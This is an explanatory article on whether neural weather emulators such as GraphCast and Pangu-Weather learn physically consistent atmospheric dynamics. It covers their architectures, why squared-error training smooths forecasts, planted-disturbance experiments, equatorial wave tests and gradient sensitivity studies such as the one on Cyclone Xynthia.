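# Do Machine-Learned Weather Emulators Learn Physically Consistent Atmospheric Dynamics?

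## How weather emulators work and what learning the physics would mean

A weather emulator is a neural network trained on records of past weather to compute the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its state at a given moment. The two best known are GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and Pangu-Weather, from Huawei. For forecasts up to about ten days ahead, emulators now match or beat physics-based models, which solve the equations of fluid motion and heat, on most standard measures of accuracy. The emulators are not given these equations. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) asked whether the networks have encoded the dynamics of the atmosphere or match patterns in whatever way gives the smallest forecast error.

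Weather emulators produce skilful forecasts after training on about forty years of records. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz was among those who doubted that past data alone could make this possible, and *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records.

### Two ways to step the weather forward

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each cell. It calculates how fast each quantity is changing from the values in the cell and its neighbours, using Newton's second law for air on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass and the thermodynamics of a gas. The solver multiplies these rates by a short time step, adds the result to the current state, and repeats. In a simple solver, the step must be short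 enough that a wave does not cross more than about one cell per step. With cells 30 km wide and a wave moving at 300 m/s, that means steps under about 100 seconds.

Clouds, turbulence and much of the rain happen at scales smaller than a grid cell. Modellers represent them with parameterisations, semi-empirical formulas that estimate their net effect on the cell. Fitting these formulas to historical data remains a manual process, according to *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023). A "physics-based" model therefore relies partly on first principles and partly on careful adjustment. The leading example is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Emulators are usually compared with HRES, its high-resolution single forecast.

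An emulator replaces all of this with one learned function:

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

Here x is the global state of the atmosphere, NN is the network, and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours, so one pass through the network covers a period that would take the simple solver above hundreds of steps. The network is trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model to give a complete global map for every hour. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as the next input. This is called a rollout, and its errors accumulate from step to step.

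### GraphCast, step by step

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) represents the weather with 227 numbers at each point of a 0.25° grid (about 28 km at the equator). Five are surface variables: temperature at 2 metres, the two components of the wind at 10 metres, sea-level pressure and precipitation. The other 222 are the values of six quantities at 37 pressure levels: temperature, the two horizontal wind components, vertical wind speed, specific humidity and geopotential (the height of the pressure level multiplied by the acceleration of gravity). The grid has just over a million points, so one global state contains about 236 million numbers.

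GraphCast departs slightly from the formula above by reading two states, the current one and the one six hours earlier. In early trials, two states worked better than one, and a third added little. GraphCast also receives inputs that need no forecasting, such as incoming sunlight, the time of day and year, ground height, and which points are land. Latitude enters as its cosine, which is the same at 45° north and 45° south, so the network has to use its other inputs to infer the direction of the Coriolis force, which deflects moving air sideways and reverses between the hemispheres.

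In the first of three stages, an encoder transfers the grid data to a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe. The mesh is made by splitting each triangular face of an icosahedron into four, six times in succession. It keeps the edges from every level, so edge lengths range from about 110 km to about 7,000 km.

GraphCast then runs 16 rounds of message passing. In each round, a small network computes a message for every edge from the numbers stored on the edge and at its two ends. Every node adds up its incoming messages, and another small network uses the sum to update the node. The rounds have the same form but separate weights. Finally, a decoder uses the three mesh nodes around each grid point to compute the change there over six hours, and GraphCast adds this change to the current state.

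Long edges let distant regions interact with little computation, but they also remove the physical limit on how fast a signal can travel. In one six-hour step, sound travels about 7,300 km, but sixteen rounds over 7,000 km edges can carry a signal to the far side of the planet. Pangu-Weather has a different architecture but also lacks a built-in speed limit, so before testing it, Hakim and Masanam guessed that a small local disturbance would immediately produce a global response.

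The training objective is a weighted squared error:

L = average of Σ sⱼ wⱼ aᵢ (x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

The average runs over start dates, lead times and grid points i, and the sum runs over the variables j. The forecast is x̂ and the ERA5 value is x. The factor sⱼ divides by the variance of each variable's six-hour changes to put the variables on a common scale, aᵢ is the area of the grid cell, and wⱼ weights levels by pressure, as a proxy for air density. The weight wⱼ is about the only physics in the objective. No term penalises a forecast that creates mass or energy, or whose winds are inconsistent with its pressure field.

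Lam and colleagues trained the final GraphCast network on data from 1979–2017, about 57,000 snapshots at four a day. They first made 300,000 updates on single six-hour steps, then 11,000 on rollouts that grew from 2 steps to 12 (three days). GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast, a rollout of 40 steps, in under a minute on one specialised chip, whereas the IFS needed about an hour on a cluster of 11,664 cores. On the weather of 2018, GraphCast had a lower error than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time.

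### Two balances that tie the variables together

In the real atmosphere the 227 numbers at a point are far from independent, and two near-exact relations do much of the tying.

Geostrophic balance is the near-equality of the Coriolis force and the horizontal pressure-gradient force, outside the tropics and at scales of hundreds of kilometres and more. On a surface of constant pressure with height Z it reads:

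u = −(g/f) ∂Z/∂y, v = (g/f) ∂Z/∂x, where f = 2Ω sin φ

Here u is the eastward wind, v is the northward wind, x points east, y points north, g is gravitational acceleration, Ω is the Earth's rotation rate (7.29 × 10⁻⁵ per second) and φ is the latitude. Suppose the 500 hPa surface drops by 100 m over 1,000 km at latitude 45°. Then f is 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ per second, and the wind speed is 9.81 × (100 / 1,000,000) / (1.03 × 10⁻⁴), or about 9.5 m/s. The wind blows along the height contours, with low heights on its left in the northern hemisphere. At the equator f is zero, so the relation fails.

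Hydrostatic balance is the near-equality of gravity and the vertical pressure-gradient force:

∂p/∂z = −ρg

The density of the air is ρ. Combined with the gas law, this fixes the thickness of the layer between two pressure levels p₁ and p₂:

Z₂ − Z₁ = (R T̄ / g) ln(p₁/p₂)

R is the gas constant of air, 287 J per kg per kelvin, and T̄ is the layer's mean temperature, with a small correction for moisture. Between 1,000 and 500 hPa, each extra kelvin makes the layer about 20 m thicker. Together, the two balances also mean that horizontal temperature differences control how the wind changes with height, because they tilt the upper pressure surfaces more than the lower ones.

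GraphCast outputs wind, height and temperature as separate numbers, and neither its architecture nor its training objective enforces the physical relations between them. If a forecast satisfies these relations, it does so because of what the model learned in training.

### What squared error rewards

The objective has a side effect that runs through nearly all the evidence on emulators. Given today's state x, known only at limited resolution, many futures y are possible. The expected squared error of a forecast ŷ splits into two parts:

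E[(y − ŷ)² | x] = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − ŷ)²

The forecaster cannot change the first part. The second is zero when ŷ equals the conditional mean E[y | x], the average of all the outcomes that could follow. So training on squared error pushes a network towards that average. If a storm 20 hPa deep is equally likely to end up in either of two places 1,000 km apart, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error shows a 10 hPa low in each place, which will certainly not happen. As lead time grows, more outcomes become possible and the average gets smoother.

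Meteorologists call this effect the double penalty. A forecast that puts the right storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it did not. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) derives this effect for a single variable of unit variance. A forecast with amplitude σ and correlation ρ with the truth has an expected squared error of 1 − 2ρσ + σ², which is smallest at σ = ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with realistic amplitude (σ = 1) has an error of 1.0, no better than forecasting the climatological average, while one with half that amplitude has an error of 0.75.

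Training penalises position errors most heavily for small features. For a displacement of 50 km, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that the penalty is 1,600 times as large for a thunderstorm complex as for a planet-sized wave. That figure relies on an approximation for small displacements, but 50 km is already a quarter of the smaller system's wavelength, and the paper's full formula gives about 1,300. With either figure, leaving the small system out gives a lower training error than misplacing it. Lam and colleagues found that longer training rollouts lowered GraphCast's error at long lead times but made its forecasts blurrier. Pangu-Weather was trained on absolute error, which favours the median over the mean but also smooths forecasts.

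Smoothing explains only some kinds of physical inconsistency. The two balances are linear (apart from the moisture correction), so the average of many balanced states is itself balanced. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the wind speed, so averaging different winds reduces it. For example, a 20 m/s westerly and a 20 m/s easterly average to calm air, which has no kinetic energy. A network that outputs the conditional mean should therefore lose energy at small scales, but its winds should still fit its height field. If a network instead outputs the median at each point, its winds may not fit its height field.

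### Where emulators stand in 2026

Ensemble emulators are the main answer to smoothing. A deterministic emulator gives one forecast, while an ensemble emulator gives many samples from the range of possible weather, each of which should look like a real day. Google DeepMind's GenCast does this with diffusion, which turns random noise into a forecast over many passes through the network. ECMWF's AIFS ENS, the ensemble version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, injects noise and needs one pass per step. Its training objective builds on the continuous ranked probability score:

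CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent members of the ensemble, and y is what happened. The first term penalizes error and the second rewards spread, so a network that always gives the same smooth average scores badly. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* lists other models that have adopted this approach, including DeepMind's Functional Generative Networks, the design behind WeatherNext 2.

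Hybrid models take a different route. Kochkov and colleagues built NeuralGCM, which keeps a numerical solver for the large-scale flow and gives a neural network only the job of the parameterisations, column by column. The solver uses the hydrostatic form of the equations, so NeuralGCM did not have to learn hydrostatic balance. (Forecast centres also say "hybrid" for something else: a complete physics-based model that they nudge towards an emulator's large-scale forecast.)

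Emulators are now part of routine forecasting. ECMWF has run the deterministic AIFS Single operationally since 25 February 2025, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) found that it outperformed the IFS at the great majority of lead times and variables. AIFS ENS, which produces 51 forecasts per run, followed on 1 July 2025. When version 2 of both went live in May 2026, ECMWF stopped running emulators from outside developers and dropped the separate HRES forecast, which duplicated another run (ECMWF, 2026). Google released WeatherNext 3 that September. On 4 December, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) described experimental forecasts that extend six weeks ahead and move in 24-hour steps to limit how much error builds up during the rollout.

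Emulators do not outperform physics-based models on every measure. In raw ensemble forecasts of wind speed at 10 metres, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was substantially better than its emulator at every lead time (*AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, 2026). In *WP-MIP*, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) compare models from 11 forecasting institutions. They call the emulators' ten-day forecasts highly accurate but still find unphysical smoothing in them.

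### Five things that "has learned the physics" can mean

The two alternatives Hakim and Masanam pose can both be true. A network may learn to approximate the dynamics because doing so reduces its forecast error. It is more useful to split "has learned the physics" into separate claims, since each needs its own kind of test and an emulator can satisfy one while failing another.

**Its output obeys known constraints.** Winds are consistent with the height field, each layer has the thickness its temperature implies, the total mass of air stays constant, and each scale of motion has a realistic amount of energy. Anyone with the forecast files can check this, and *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) offers a framework for doing so. Passing is weak evidence that an emulator has learned anything deeper, because the training maps very nearly obey the same constraints, and a model that imitates those maps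 well would too. Developers can also impose a constraint directly, as ECMWF does when it stops AIFS ENS from forecasting negative rainfall. The checks are still needed alongside accuracy scores, because correcting a physical error may not improve the scores. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the new AIFS Single gets the Hadley circulation right (the overturning in which tropical air rises and then sinks in the subtropics), whereas the old version made vertical motion too strong at the top of the atmosphere. This correction did not directly lead to better verification scores.

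**It responds correctly to interventions.** An experimenter can add a heat source, plant a low-pressure system, or remove all the moisture, then watch what follows. Hakim and Masanam point out that local disturbances are especially informative because physics limits how fast their effects can spread. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes another version, in which the experimenters supply perfect values for one variable, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast and check whether the uncorrected variables also improve. No archive holds the right answer to such an experiment, so it has to come from theory or a physics-based simulation. Weather suits this kind of test well because both are available. But an artificial starting state may resemble nothing in the training data, so a failure could mean either that the emulator hasn't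 learned the physics or that the starting state was too unfamiliar.

**Its errors grow as they do in the atmosphere.** Researchers can test this by running a model twice from almost identical states and measuring how fast the two forecasts separate. In the real atmosphere, and in physics-based models with fine enough grids, the smaller the initial difference, the faster it grows, because tiny errors in small, fast motions multiply quickly and then spread to the large ones. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it sets a limit on forecasting that better observations cannot remove. An emulator could be very accurate on average and still get this wrong, which would mislead its users about how much forecasts would improve with better observations.

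An emulator that has learned the physics should behave correctly outside its training data. The cleanest test is to train an emulator on a record without strong hurricanes, then start it from the early stages of one. Meteorologists call an event that is physically possible but absent from the record a gray swan. A warmer climate is a harder test because there are no observations to check the result against. Reproducing the warming of recent decades is weak evidence, because the emulators were trained on a record that contains it. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) makes this objection, and notes that most of the eight emulators it tests cool the stratosphere although nothing in their inputs would cause the cooling.

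**Its internal variables correspond to physical ones and causally affect its forecasts.** The previous four claims concern behaviour, while this one concerns mechanism and comes closest to what people mean by a world model. A researcher might look among the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) for a quantity such as the strength of a cyclone's rotation. Finding it is not enough, because activations contain much information that the network never uses. The researcher also has to change that quantity inside the network and see whether the forecast changes as physics would require. An emulator might pass every behavioural test using internal quantities that no meteorologist would recognise. Whether that should count against it depends partly on what one means by "learned".

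### The training data come from a physics-based model too

ERA5 complicates all five claims because its values come from a weather model as well as from measurements. ECMWF produced it by running a 2016 version of the IFS on a 31 km grid with 137 levels and, in each 12-hour window, searching for the state that best fitted both the observations and a short forecast from the previous window. Observations dominate where they are dense, but where they are sparse, or where no instrument measures a quantity directly, the values come largely from the IFS, including its parameterisations. An emulator that has learned how rain relates to rising air in ERA5 may therefore have learned the relationship in the IFS.

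An emulator can fit the system that produced its training data so closely that its forecasts get worse when that system changes. AIFS starts each forecast from the IFS's estimate of current conditions. When ECMWF revised the IFS for its 2026 upgrade, Clare and colleagues found that the old AIFS's errors in 2-metre temperature rose by up to 20%, and they had to fine-tune the new version on data from the revised IFS.

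In each assimilation window, ERA5 pulls the state back towards the observations, so its successive states do not follow any single set of equations. Networks trained on ERA5 therefore learn from data whose mass and energy budgets never close perfectly. For this reason, Hassanzadeh and colleagues repeated their experiments with emulators trained on the output of a climate model, PlaSim, whose equations hold from one step to the next.

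How much this complication matters depends on the claim. The IFS closely reproduces the atmosphere's geostrophic balance, wave speeds and growth of storms on a jet stream, and an emulator that recovers them has still done so without being given the equations. The complication matters more for tropical rain, the most intense storms and anything smaller than a few grid cells, where the IFS is itself uncertain. It also means that agreement between an emulator and a physics-based simulation is less independent than it looks.

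Developers have begun to train emulators on observations. *WeatherNext 3* identifies inherited bias as a shortcoming of emulators that learn only from such reconstructions, and adds satellite rainfall estimates and weather-station readings to the training targets. ECMWF has gone further with AI-DOP, a version of AIFS that learns from observations alone. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype, now running in real time, that processes the latest 30 hours of satellite, station, balloon and aircraft data before it starts to forecast. Running the same tests on such a network would help to show which dynamics emulators learn from the atmosphere and which they learn from the IFS.

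## Pangu-Weather and the response to small disturbances

Hakim and Masanam tested Pangu-Weather on four standard problems in atmospheric dynamics: a steady heat source in the tropics, a trough on the Pacific jet stream, a dip in the pressure field with no wind around it, and a weak low of the kind that can grow into a hurricane. Theory and decades of physics-based simulation give roughly the same expected result for each. No day in ERA5 matches any of the four starting states.

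### Holding the average atmosphere still

In real weather a small disturbance soon disappears among everything else that is changing. Hakim and Masanam planted theirs in an average atmosphere instead: the December–February mean of ERA5 for the first three problems and the July–September mean for the hurricane. Such an average is smoother than any real day. It is also not an equilibrium, so Pangu-Weather forecasts a change from it even when nobody has disturbed it. They ran the network N once from the average state x̄, recorded the change,

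d = N(x̄) − x̄

and subtracted that change after every later step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − d + f

If x starts at x̄ and f is zero, the right-hand side is N(x̄) − N(x̄) + x̄, which equals x̄. The average atmosphere therefore does not change over time, and any change in a run comes from the disturbance. The term f is a forcing that the experimenters add at every step, and only the heating experiment uses it.

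For a small departure x′ from the average x̄, the scheme reduces to x′(t+1) ≈ N′x′(t) + f, where N′ is the derivative of the network at x̄, which measures how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Training scored the network's forecasts but not this derivative directly, so a network could forecast states like those in its training data well and still respond inaccurately to small changes in them.

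Hakim and Masanam also confined each disturbance to one region by multiplying it by a function that falls to exactly zero at a set distance. A wave that carries energy at 30 m/s travels about 2,600 km in a day, so a trough near Japan should have almost no effect on Brazil a day later. But the past weather record contains statistical links between distant regions, and a network that had learned those links without the dynamics behind them might change the weather everywhere at once. Hakim and Masanam had expected this global response, but none of the four experiments produced it.

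### A heat source over Indonesia

The first experiment warmed the tropical air by 0.1 K per day between the 1,000 and 200 hPa levels, in a band within 15° of the equator centred on 120°E. In the theory of Taroh Matsuno and Adrian Gill, such heating sends out two kinds of equatorial wave in opposite directions. Kelvin waves travel east along the equator and leave behind low-level winds that blow towards the heating. Rossby waves travel west, more slowly, and leave a pair of cyclones, one on each side of the equator. After 20 days the winds at 850 hPa showed both patterns.

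Theory also predicts an effect far from the tropics. Air rising over the heat source spreads out aloft and disturbs the westerly winds, which then carry a chain of alternating highs and lows towards the poles and downstream. Pangu-Weather produced such a wave train in both hemispheres. It was stronger in the Northern Hemisphere, where the winter jet guides the waves better. After five days the 500 hPa height had risen only slightly over the heating, but by day 20 the largest anomalies in the wave train exceeded 100 m.

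The early response passes a simple check. If the heat had stayed where Hakim and Masanam added it, five days of heating would have warmed the column by 0.5 K and raised the 500 hPa surface by about 10 m. The contours on their day 5 map are only 0.3 m apart, so the actual rise was probably much smaller, as expected in the tropics, where rising air cools as it expands and offsets most of the heating.

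The late response is harder to interpret. Constant heating should produce waves that level off, but the response kept growing, and the contour interval needed to map it rose from 0.3 m at day 5 to 2 m at day 10 and 20 m at day 20. Heating anomalies during a strong El Niño are many times larger than 0.1 K per day, yet they shift winter heights by a comparable amount. Much of the growth after day 10 therefore probably came from the instability of the average jet stream, which amplifies almost any disturbance. A physics-based model held steady in the same way would also show this growth, perhaps at a different rate, but nobody ran one for comparison.

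### A trough on the Pacific jet

The second experiment concerns how storms form outside the tropics. These storms draw their energy from the temperature contrast between the subtropics and the poles. Air rises ahead of an upper-level trough, and surface pressure falls there. The winds around the resulting surface low carry warm air poleward and cold air equatorward, which strengthens the trough above. This feedback continues while the trough is west of the surface low, and growth stops when the two line up.

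Hakim and Masanam placed a trough at 40°N, 150°E, off Japan, where Pacific storms commonly begin. After two days a surface low had formed east of the trough, and highs had appeared aloft on both sides of the trough. By day 4 the single trough had become a packet of waves reaching western North America, and the first surface low lay almost directly below the upper trough, as in a mature storm. The packet's leading edge moved faster than any single trough in it, as it does in the real atmosphere. Behind the main storm, smaller lows with warm centres developed from the surface upwards. They resemble polar lows, which form when cold air crosses warmer water. Repeating the experiment with the summer average produced much weaker storms and no polar lows.

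This is the least demanding of the four tests because the trough is a typical one. It was built by regressing every variable in ERA5 against the 500 hPa height at the chosen point, which gives the temperature, wind and humidity that usually accompany a trough there. The starting state as a whole never occurred, but the training data contain thousands of examples of how similar troughs developed. A network that had only memorised the usual sequence could therefore predict much of this one's development.

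### A dip with no wind

In the third experiment, Hakim and Masanam kept the same dip of about 100 m in the 500 hPa surface but removed the wind, the temperature anomaly, and the extension to the levels above and below that would normally accompany it. Such a state never occurs naturally on this scale. Without wind there is no Coriolis force to oppose the pressure gradient, so the air should first flow straight into the low. As it speeds up, the Coriolis force should turn it to the right until it circles the low along the height contours. Meanwhile, the low should partly fill.

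| Time | Lowest height anomaly | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 m | none |
| 1 hour | −89 m | about 5 m/s, blowing inward |
| 3 hours | −74 m | about 10 m/s, still inward but turned clockwise |
| 6 hours | −58 m | nearly parallel to the contours |

Newton's second law gives a rough check on the first hour. The function that confines the dip gives its flank a slope of about 1 m in 10 km. Gravity times that slope is 0.001 m/s², which would accelerate still air to a little under 4 m/s in an hour. The dip's shape makes the slope somewhat steeper, so 5 m/s is about right. The wind's turning rate also fits. At 40°N, the Coriolis force turns freely moving air by 90° in 4.7 hours, while Hakim and Masanam, using a pendulum as a guide, estimate about 9 hours. The experiment has output at only three times, which is too few to distinguish the two.

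They also put the dip on the equator, where the Coriolis force vanishes. The wind blew directly towards the centre and turned more slowly, in opposite directions on either side of the equator. Signals spread east and west along the equator at about 20 m/s, a typical speed for tropical gravity waves, and a fainter signal moved at about the speed of sound.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper. Real weather outside the tropics stays close to balance, so the training data contain almost no examples of large-scale air starting from rest beside a steep pressure gradient. The network therefore had to learn the sequence from something more general than similar cases. It could still have learned a simpler rule that wind and height fields move towards balance within hours, but that rule would not obviously produce the inward rush first.

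### Seeds of Atlantic hurricanes

Tropical storms gain energy when water vapour evaporated from the sea condenses in rising air and warms the storm's core. A weak low does not draw in enough moist air to keep this going, so a hurricane needs a seed of some minimum strength. Hakim and Masanam placed a low at 15°N, 40°W and varied its depth. Lows shallower than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while deeper ones did so rapidly. The storms moved northwest around the subtropical high, as Atlantic hurricanes do. Stronger ones turned further north, which in theory happens because the storm's circulation interacts with the change in the Coriolis force with latitude. When Hakim and Masanam set the humidity to zero, a low that had grown into a strong storm died quickly.

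Pangu-Weather has no equation for condensation, so the dry run shows that its forecasts of storm growth depend on moisture. The run doesn't show much more, because hurricanes never occur in dry air, and a network that had learned only this association would also have ended the storm. The experiment also doesn't test how strong the storms should get, since the network's grid barely resolves a hurricane's core. Testing whether emulators can forecast storms stronger than any in their training data needs a different experiment.

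### One network, and no physics-based run beside it

Hakim and Masanam conclude that Pangu-Weather has encoded realistic physics, but they acknowledge the comparison's limits. They chose the four problems subjectively and judged the results against published studies, not against a physics-based model given the same disturbance. They call the agreement "qualitative, if not quantitative", and a response 30% too strong or a day too slow would have passed this test.

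These experiments also exposed a fault in Pangu-Weather. It consists of four separately trained networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. To forecast 32 hours ahead, it takes one 24-hour step, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps, because fewer steps mean less accumulated error. Under the laws of motion, the forecast does not depend on how the time is divided, but the four networks give slightly different results. In the equatorial run, the rate of change of the wind jumped whenever the forecast switched from one network to another. Hakim and Masanam found that the jumps did not harm the later forecast. They do appear in ordinary forecasts, though. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) found patchy error charts for Pangu-Weather during the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave and considers the switching a likely cause.

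Later work has extended the storm experiment to other models. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (2024) argues that emulators need tests that developers of physics-based models can skip, because effects in a physics-based solver spread locally by construction. It applies a standard test for new solvers to SFNO, the second version of the emulator FourCastNet. In this test, a small disturbance on a smooth, moist jet grows into a train of storms. The run stayed stable, and after five days the result broadly matched expectations.

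*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but quantitative test of the hybrid model NeuralGCM. The test used 526 real winter storms that formed off Japan between 1979 and 2020, rather than an artificial trough. Chen and colleagues started NeuralGCM from ERA5 on each date and compared the average forecast with the average of what happened. Over the first four days, the correlation between the forecast and observed patterns of 500 hPa height stayed above 0.8. By day 3, however, the storms were too strong and too large, by 50–63% near the surface. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the gradient of potential vorticity (a measure of spin and layering that steers storms) at jet level, which was about 1.5 times too steep over the central North Pacific.

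They also compared NeuralGCM with eight physics-based climate models, letting all of them run freely so that NeuralGCM did not have the advantage of starting from real weather. For heights near the surface, NeuralGCM matched the observed pattern better than all eight, but its errors were smaller than those of only three. Its response to El Niño, a natural analogue of the tropical heating experiment, had a correlation of 0.86 with the observed upper-level pattern, compared with an average of 0.76 for the climate models. However, NeuralGCM exaggerated the differences between the responses to El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña.

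This is the matched comparison that the Pangu-Weather experiments lacked, but NeuralGCM is a hybrid. Its solver supplies the large-scale dynamics, including the finite speed of signals, so a good score is weaker evidence of what its neural network has learned. The network's contribution is visible in NeuralGCM's storms. The model was trained on data from 2001–2018, and its storms had a normalised error of 0.45 in 1979–2000, against 0.38 over the whole period.

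### Equatorial waves with the wrong temperature

The Matsuno–Gill test covered the winds at one level. In 2025, Jalan and Sukhatme, in *Intraseasonal Equatorial Kelvin and Rossby Waves in Modern AI-ML Models*, examined the vertical structure of the same two kinds of wave in four emulators (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FourCastNet and Aurora). They ran each emulator freely for four months from ten start dates between 2019 and 2023, without adding a disturbance. They then isolated the slow, large-scale waves and averaged the strongest examples of each kind.

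All four emulators reproduced Kelvin waves well. Air converged near the surface and diverged aloft in the right places, and the waves tilted westward with height up to about 200 hPa, which many physics-based climate models get wrong. GraphCast's waves had minor faults, tilting too little and being warm near the surface where they should have been cold.

Rossby waves did not. The emulators reproduced the pairs of circulations on either side of the equator, most clearly at upper levels, but the temperature had the wrong sign in all four. In observations, rising air in these waves is cooler than its surroundings, and in the emulators it was warmer. Humidity, meanwhile, was mostly right. The speeds varied too:

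| Emulator | Kelvin waves, eastward | Rossby waves, westward |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 11.9 m/s | 4.5 m/s |
| GraphCast | 8.6 m/s | 5.6 m/s |
| FourCastNet | 10.5 m/s | 9.6 m/s |
| Aurora | 10.1 m/s | 9.7 m/s |

The slower Rossby waves of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast are closer to reality, although FourCastNet and Aurora have the better wave structure.

Jalan and Sukhatme find the failure surprising because Rossby waves consist mostly of rotating wind, which dominates large-scale tropical flow, so training on squared error should capture it. They call the mismatch between variables concerning, and it weakens the heating result. An emulator can produce plausible winds around a heat source while its temperature field is inconsistent with its vertical motion, and a map of the wind at 850 hPa would not show this. However, a four-month rollout is a hard test. Developers train emulators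 on forecasts of a few days, and GraphCast becomes unstable after about 45 days. The waves may start out correct and degrade as the emulator's climate drifts. Measuring them in the first two weeks of many forecasts would show whether they do.

### Tracing a forecast back to its starting state

Planting a disturbance shows what follows from one change. Gradient tests work in the opposite direction: they take one feature of the forecast and calculate which changes to the starting state would alter it most. Let K be that feature, for instance the average kinetic energy of the wind over a bay, and let x₀ be the starting state. After six steps, the chain rule gives

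∂K/∂x₀ = (∂K/∂x₆)(∂x₆/∂x₅) ⋯ (∂x₁/∂x₀)

Backpropagation, which gives the derivative of the error with respect to a neural network's weights during training, computes such products. Here, one backward pass gives the derivative of K with respect to every temperature, wind and humidity value in the starting state.

Meteorologists have done this with physics-based models since the 1990s by writing a second program, the adjoint model, that runs the linearised equations backwards from the forecast to the start. The adjoint model is laborious to write, especially for clouds and rain, and is reliable only for a few days, while small changes still grow roughly in proportion to their size. An emulator's gradient takes almost no extra work to obtain. It also describes only very small changes at any one point, but it is quick enough to recompute after each adjustment that a researcher can follow it through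 large changes.

The gradient also helps test whether an emulator has learned the physics. An emulator might forecast a storm correctly for the wrong reasons, for example by relying on a quantity on the far side of the globe that happened to correlate with such storms in the training data. Its gradient would then be large in places where a physics-based adjoint shows no sensitivity.

### Cyclone Xynthia

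In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) tested SFNO in this way on Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. For K they chose the kinetic energy of the near-surface wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours into the forecast. A 2014 study had already computed the same sensitivity with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based U.S. Navy model.

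The two maps look very similar. In both, the wind over the bay depends most on a filament of moisture about 40 km wide, west of the Azores. The filament lies inside an atmospheric river, a long band of humid air flowing out of the tropics. Drier air on either side of the filament would also strengthen the storm by sharpening the moisture contrast. Both maps also show an S-shaped pattern in the north–south wind off Portugal. When Baño-Medina and colleagues lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitive region moved upstream to the west, as it should in a westerly flow.

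They then changed the starting state along the gradient, by at most about 1 m/s in wind and 1 K in temperature, which is roughly the uncertainty in real measurements. This strengthened the storm, raising the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s², and the opposite change weakened it by about as much. The same changes made 20° further west, in a region of low sensitivity, had almost no effect on the forecast.

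They also found that SFNO's gradient was blurrier than COAMPS's, had lower peaks, and showed a sensitivity to the upper atmosphere that, to their knowledge, no physical principle supports. Changing the starting state altered the surface pressure less in SFNO than in COAMPS. SFNO also relied far more on geopotential than on any other variable, in this storm and in two typhoons. This reliance may partly reflect the model's inputs rather than faulty physics. SFNO receives geopotential, temperature and wind as separate inputs, although the two balances tie them together, so training can put the weight on whichever is most convenient. A gradient for geopotential alone then describes a change that would not occur in a real atmosphere.

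The paper describes the comparison as "purely qualitative". The two models started from different data, used different measures of humidity, and ran on different grids. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, although it made up only about 0.01% of the samples.

Larger comparisons have given conflicting results. In slides for an ECMWF event, Doyle, a co-author of the Xynthia study, reported correlations of 0.7 or more between machine-learned and physics-based gradients in over 100 cases, with agreement up to about 48 hours ahead. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist got less favourable results when they compared GraphCast and NeuralGCM with the adjoint of MPAS-A, another physics-based model. According to the summary of their results in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), GraphCast kept a false sensitivity at the location of the original change, lacked the upstream structure that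 physics predicts, and overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold, while NeuralGCM's gradients were noisy from one level to the next.

The false local sensitivity may arise because GraphCast adds its network's output to the current state to produce the forecast. A change to any input therefore reappears in the forecast at the same place unless the network has learned to cancel it. If a wave has moved on after six hours, the network must cancel it almost exactly at its old position. Training rewards this only as far as it reduces the forecast error.

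Laloyaux and colleagues (2025) computed gradients for GraphDOP, an ECMWF network trained only on observations, without a physics-based model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reports that they found physically coherent patterns there too, which bears on whether emulators get their dynamics from the IFS through ERA5.

### The 2021 heatwave and forecasts a month long

When the later weather is known, researchers can use gradients to search for a starting state that gives a better forecast. They run the forecast, measure its error against ERA5, backpropagate that error to the starting state, adjust the state slightly, and repeat hundreds of times. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim first tried this with GraphCast on the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. In their 2024 study, the adjusted starting state cut the ten-day error by 85%, and the gains lasted until about day 22.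 The same state improved Pangu-Weather's ten-day forecast by a comparable amount, which suggested that the adjustments had corrected errors in ERA5 rather than compensated for faults in GraphCast.

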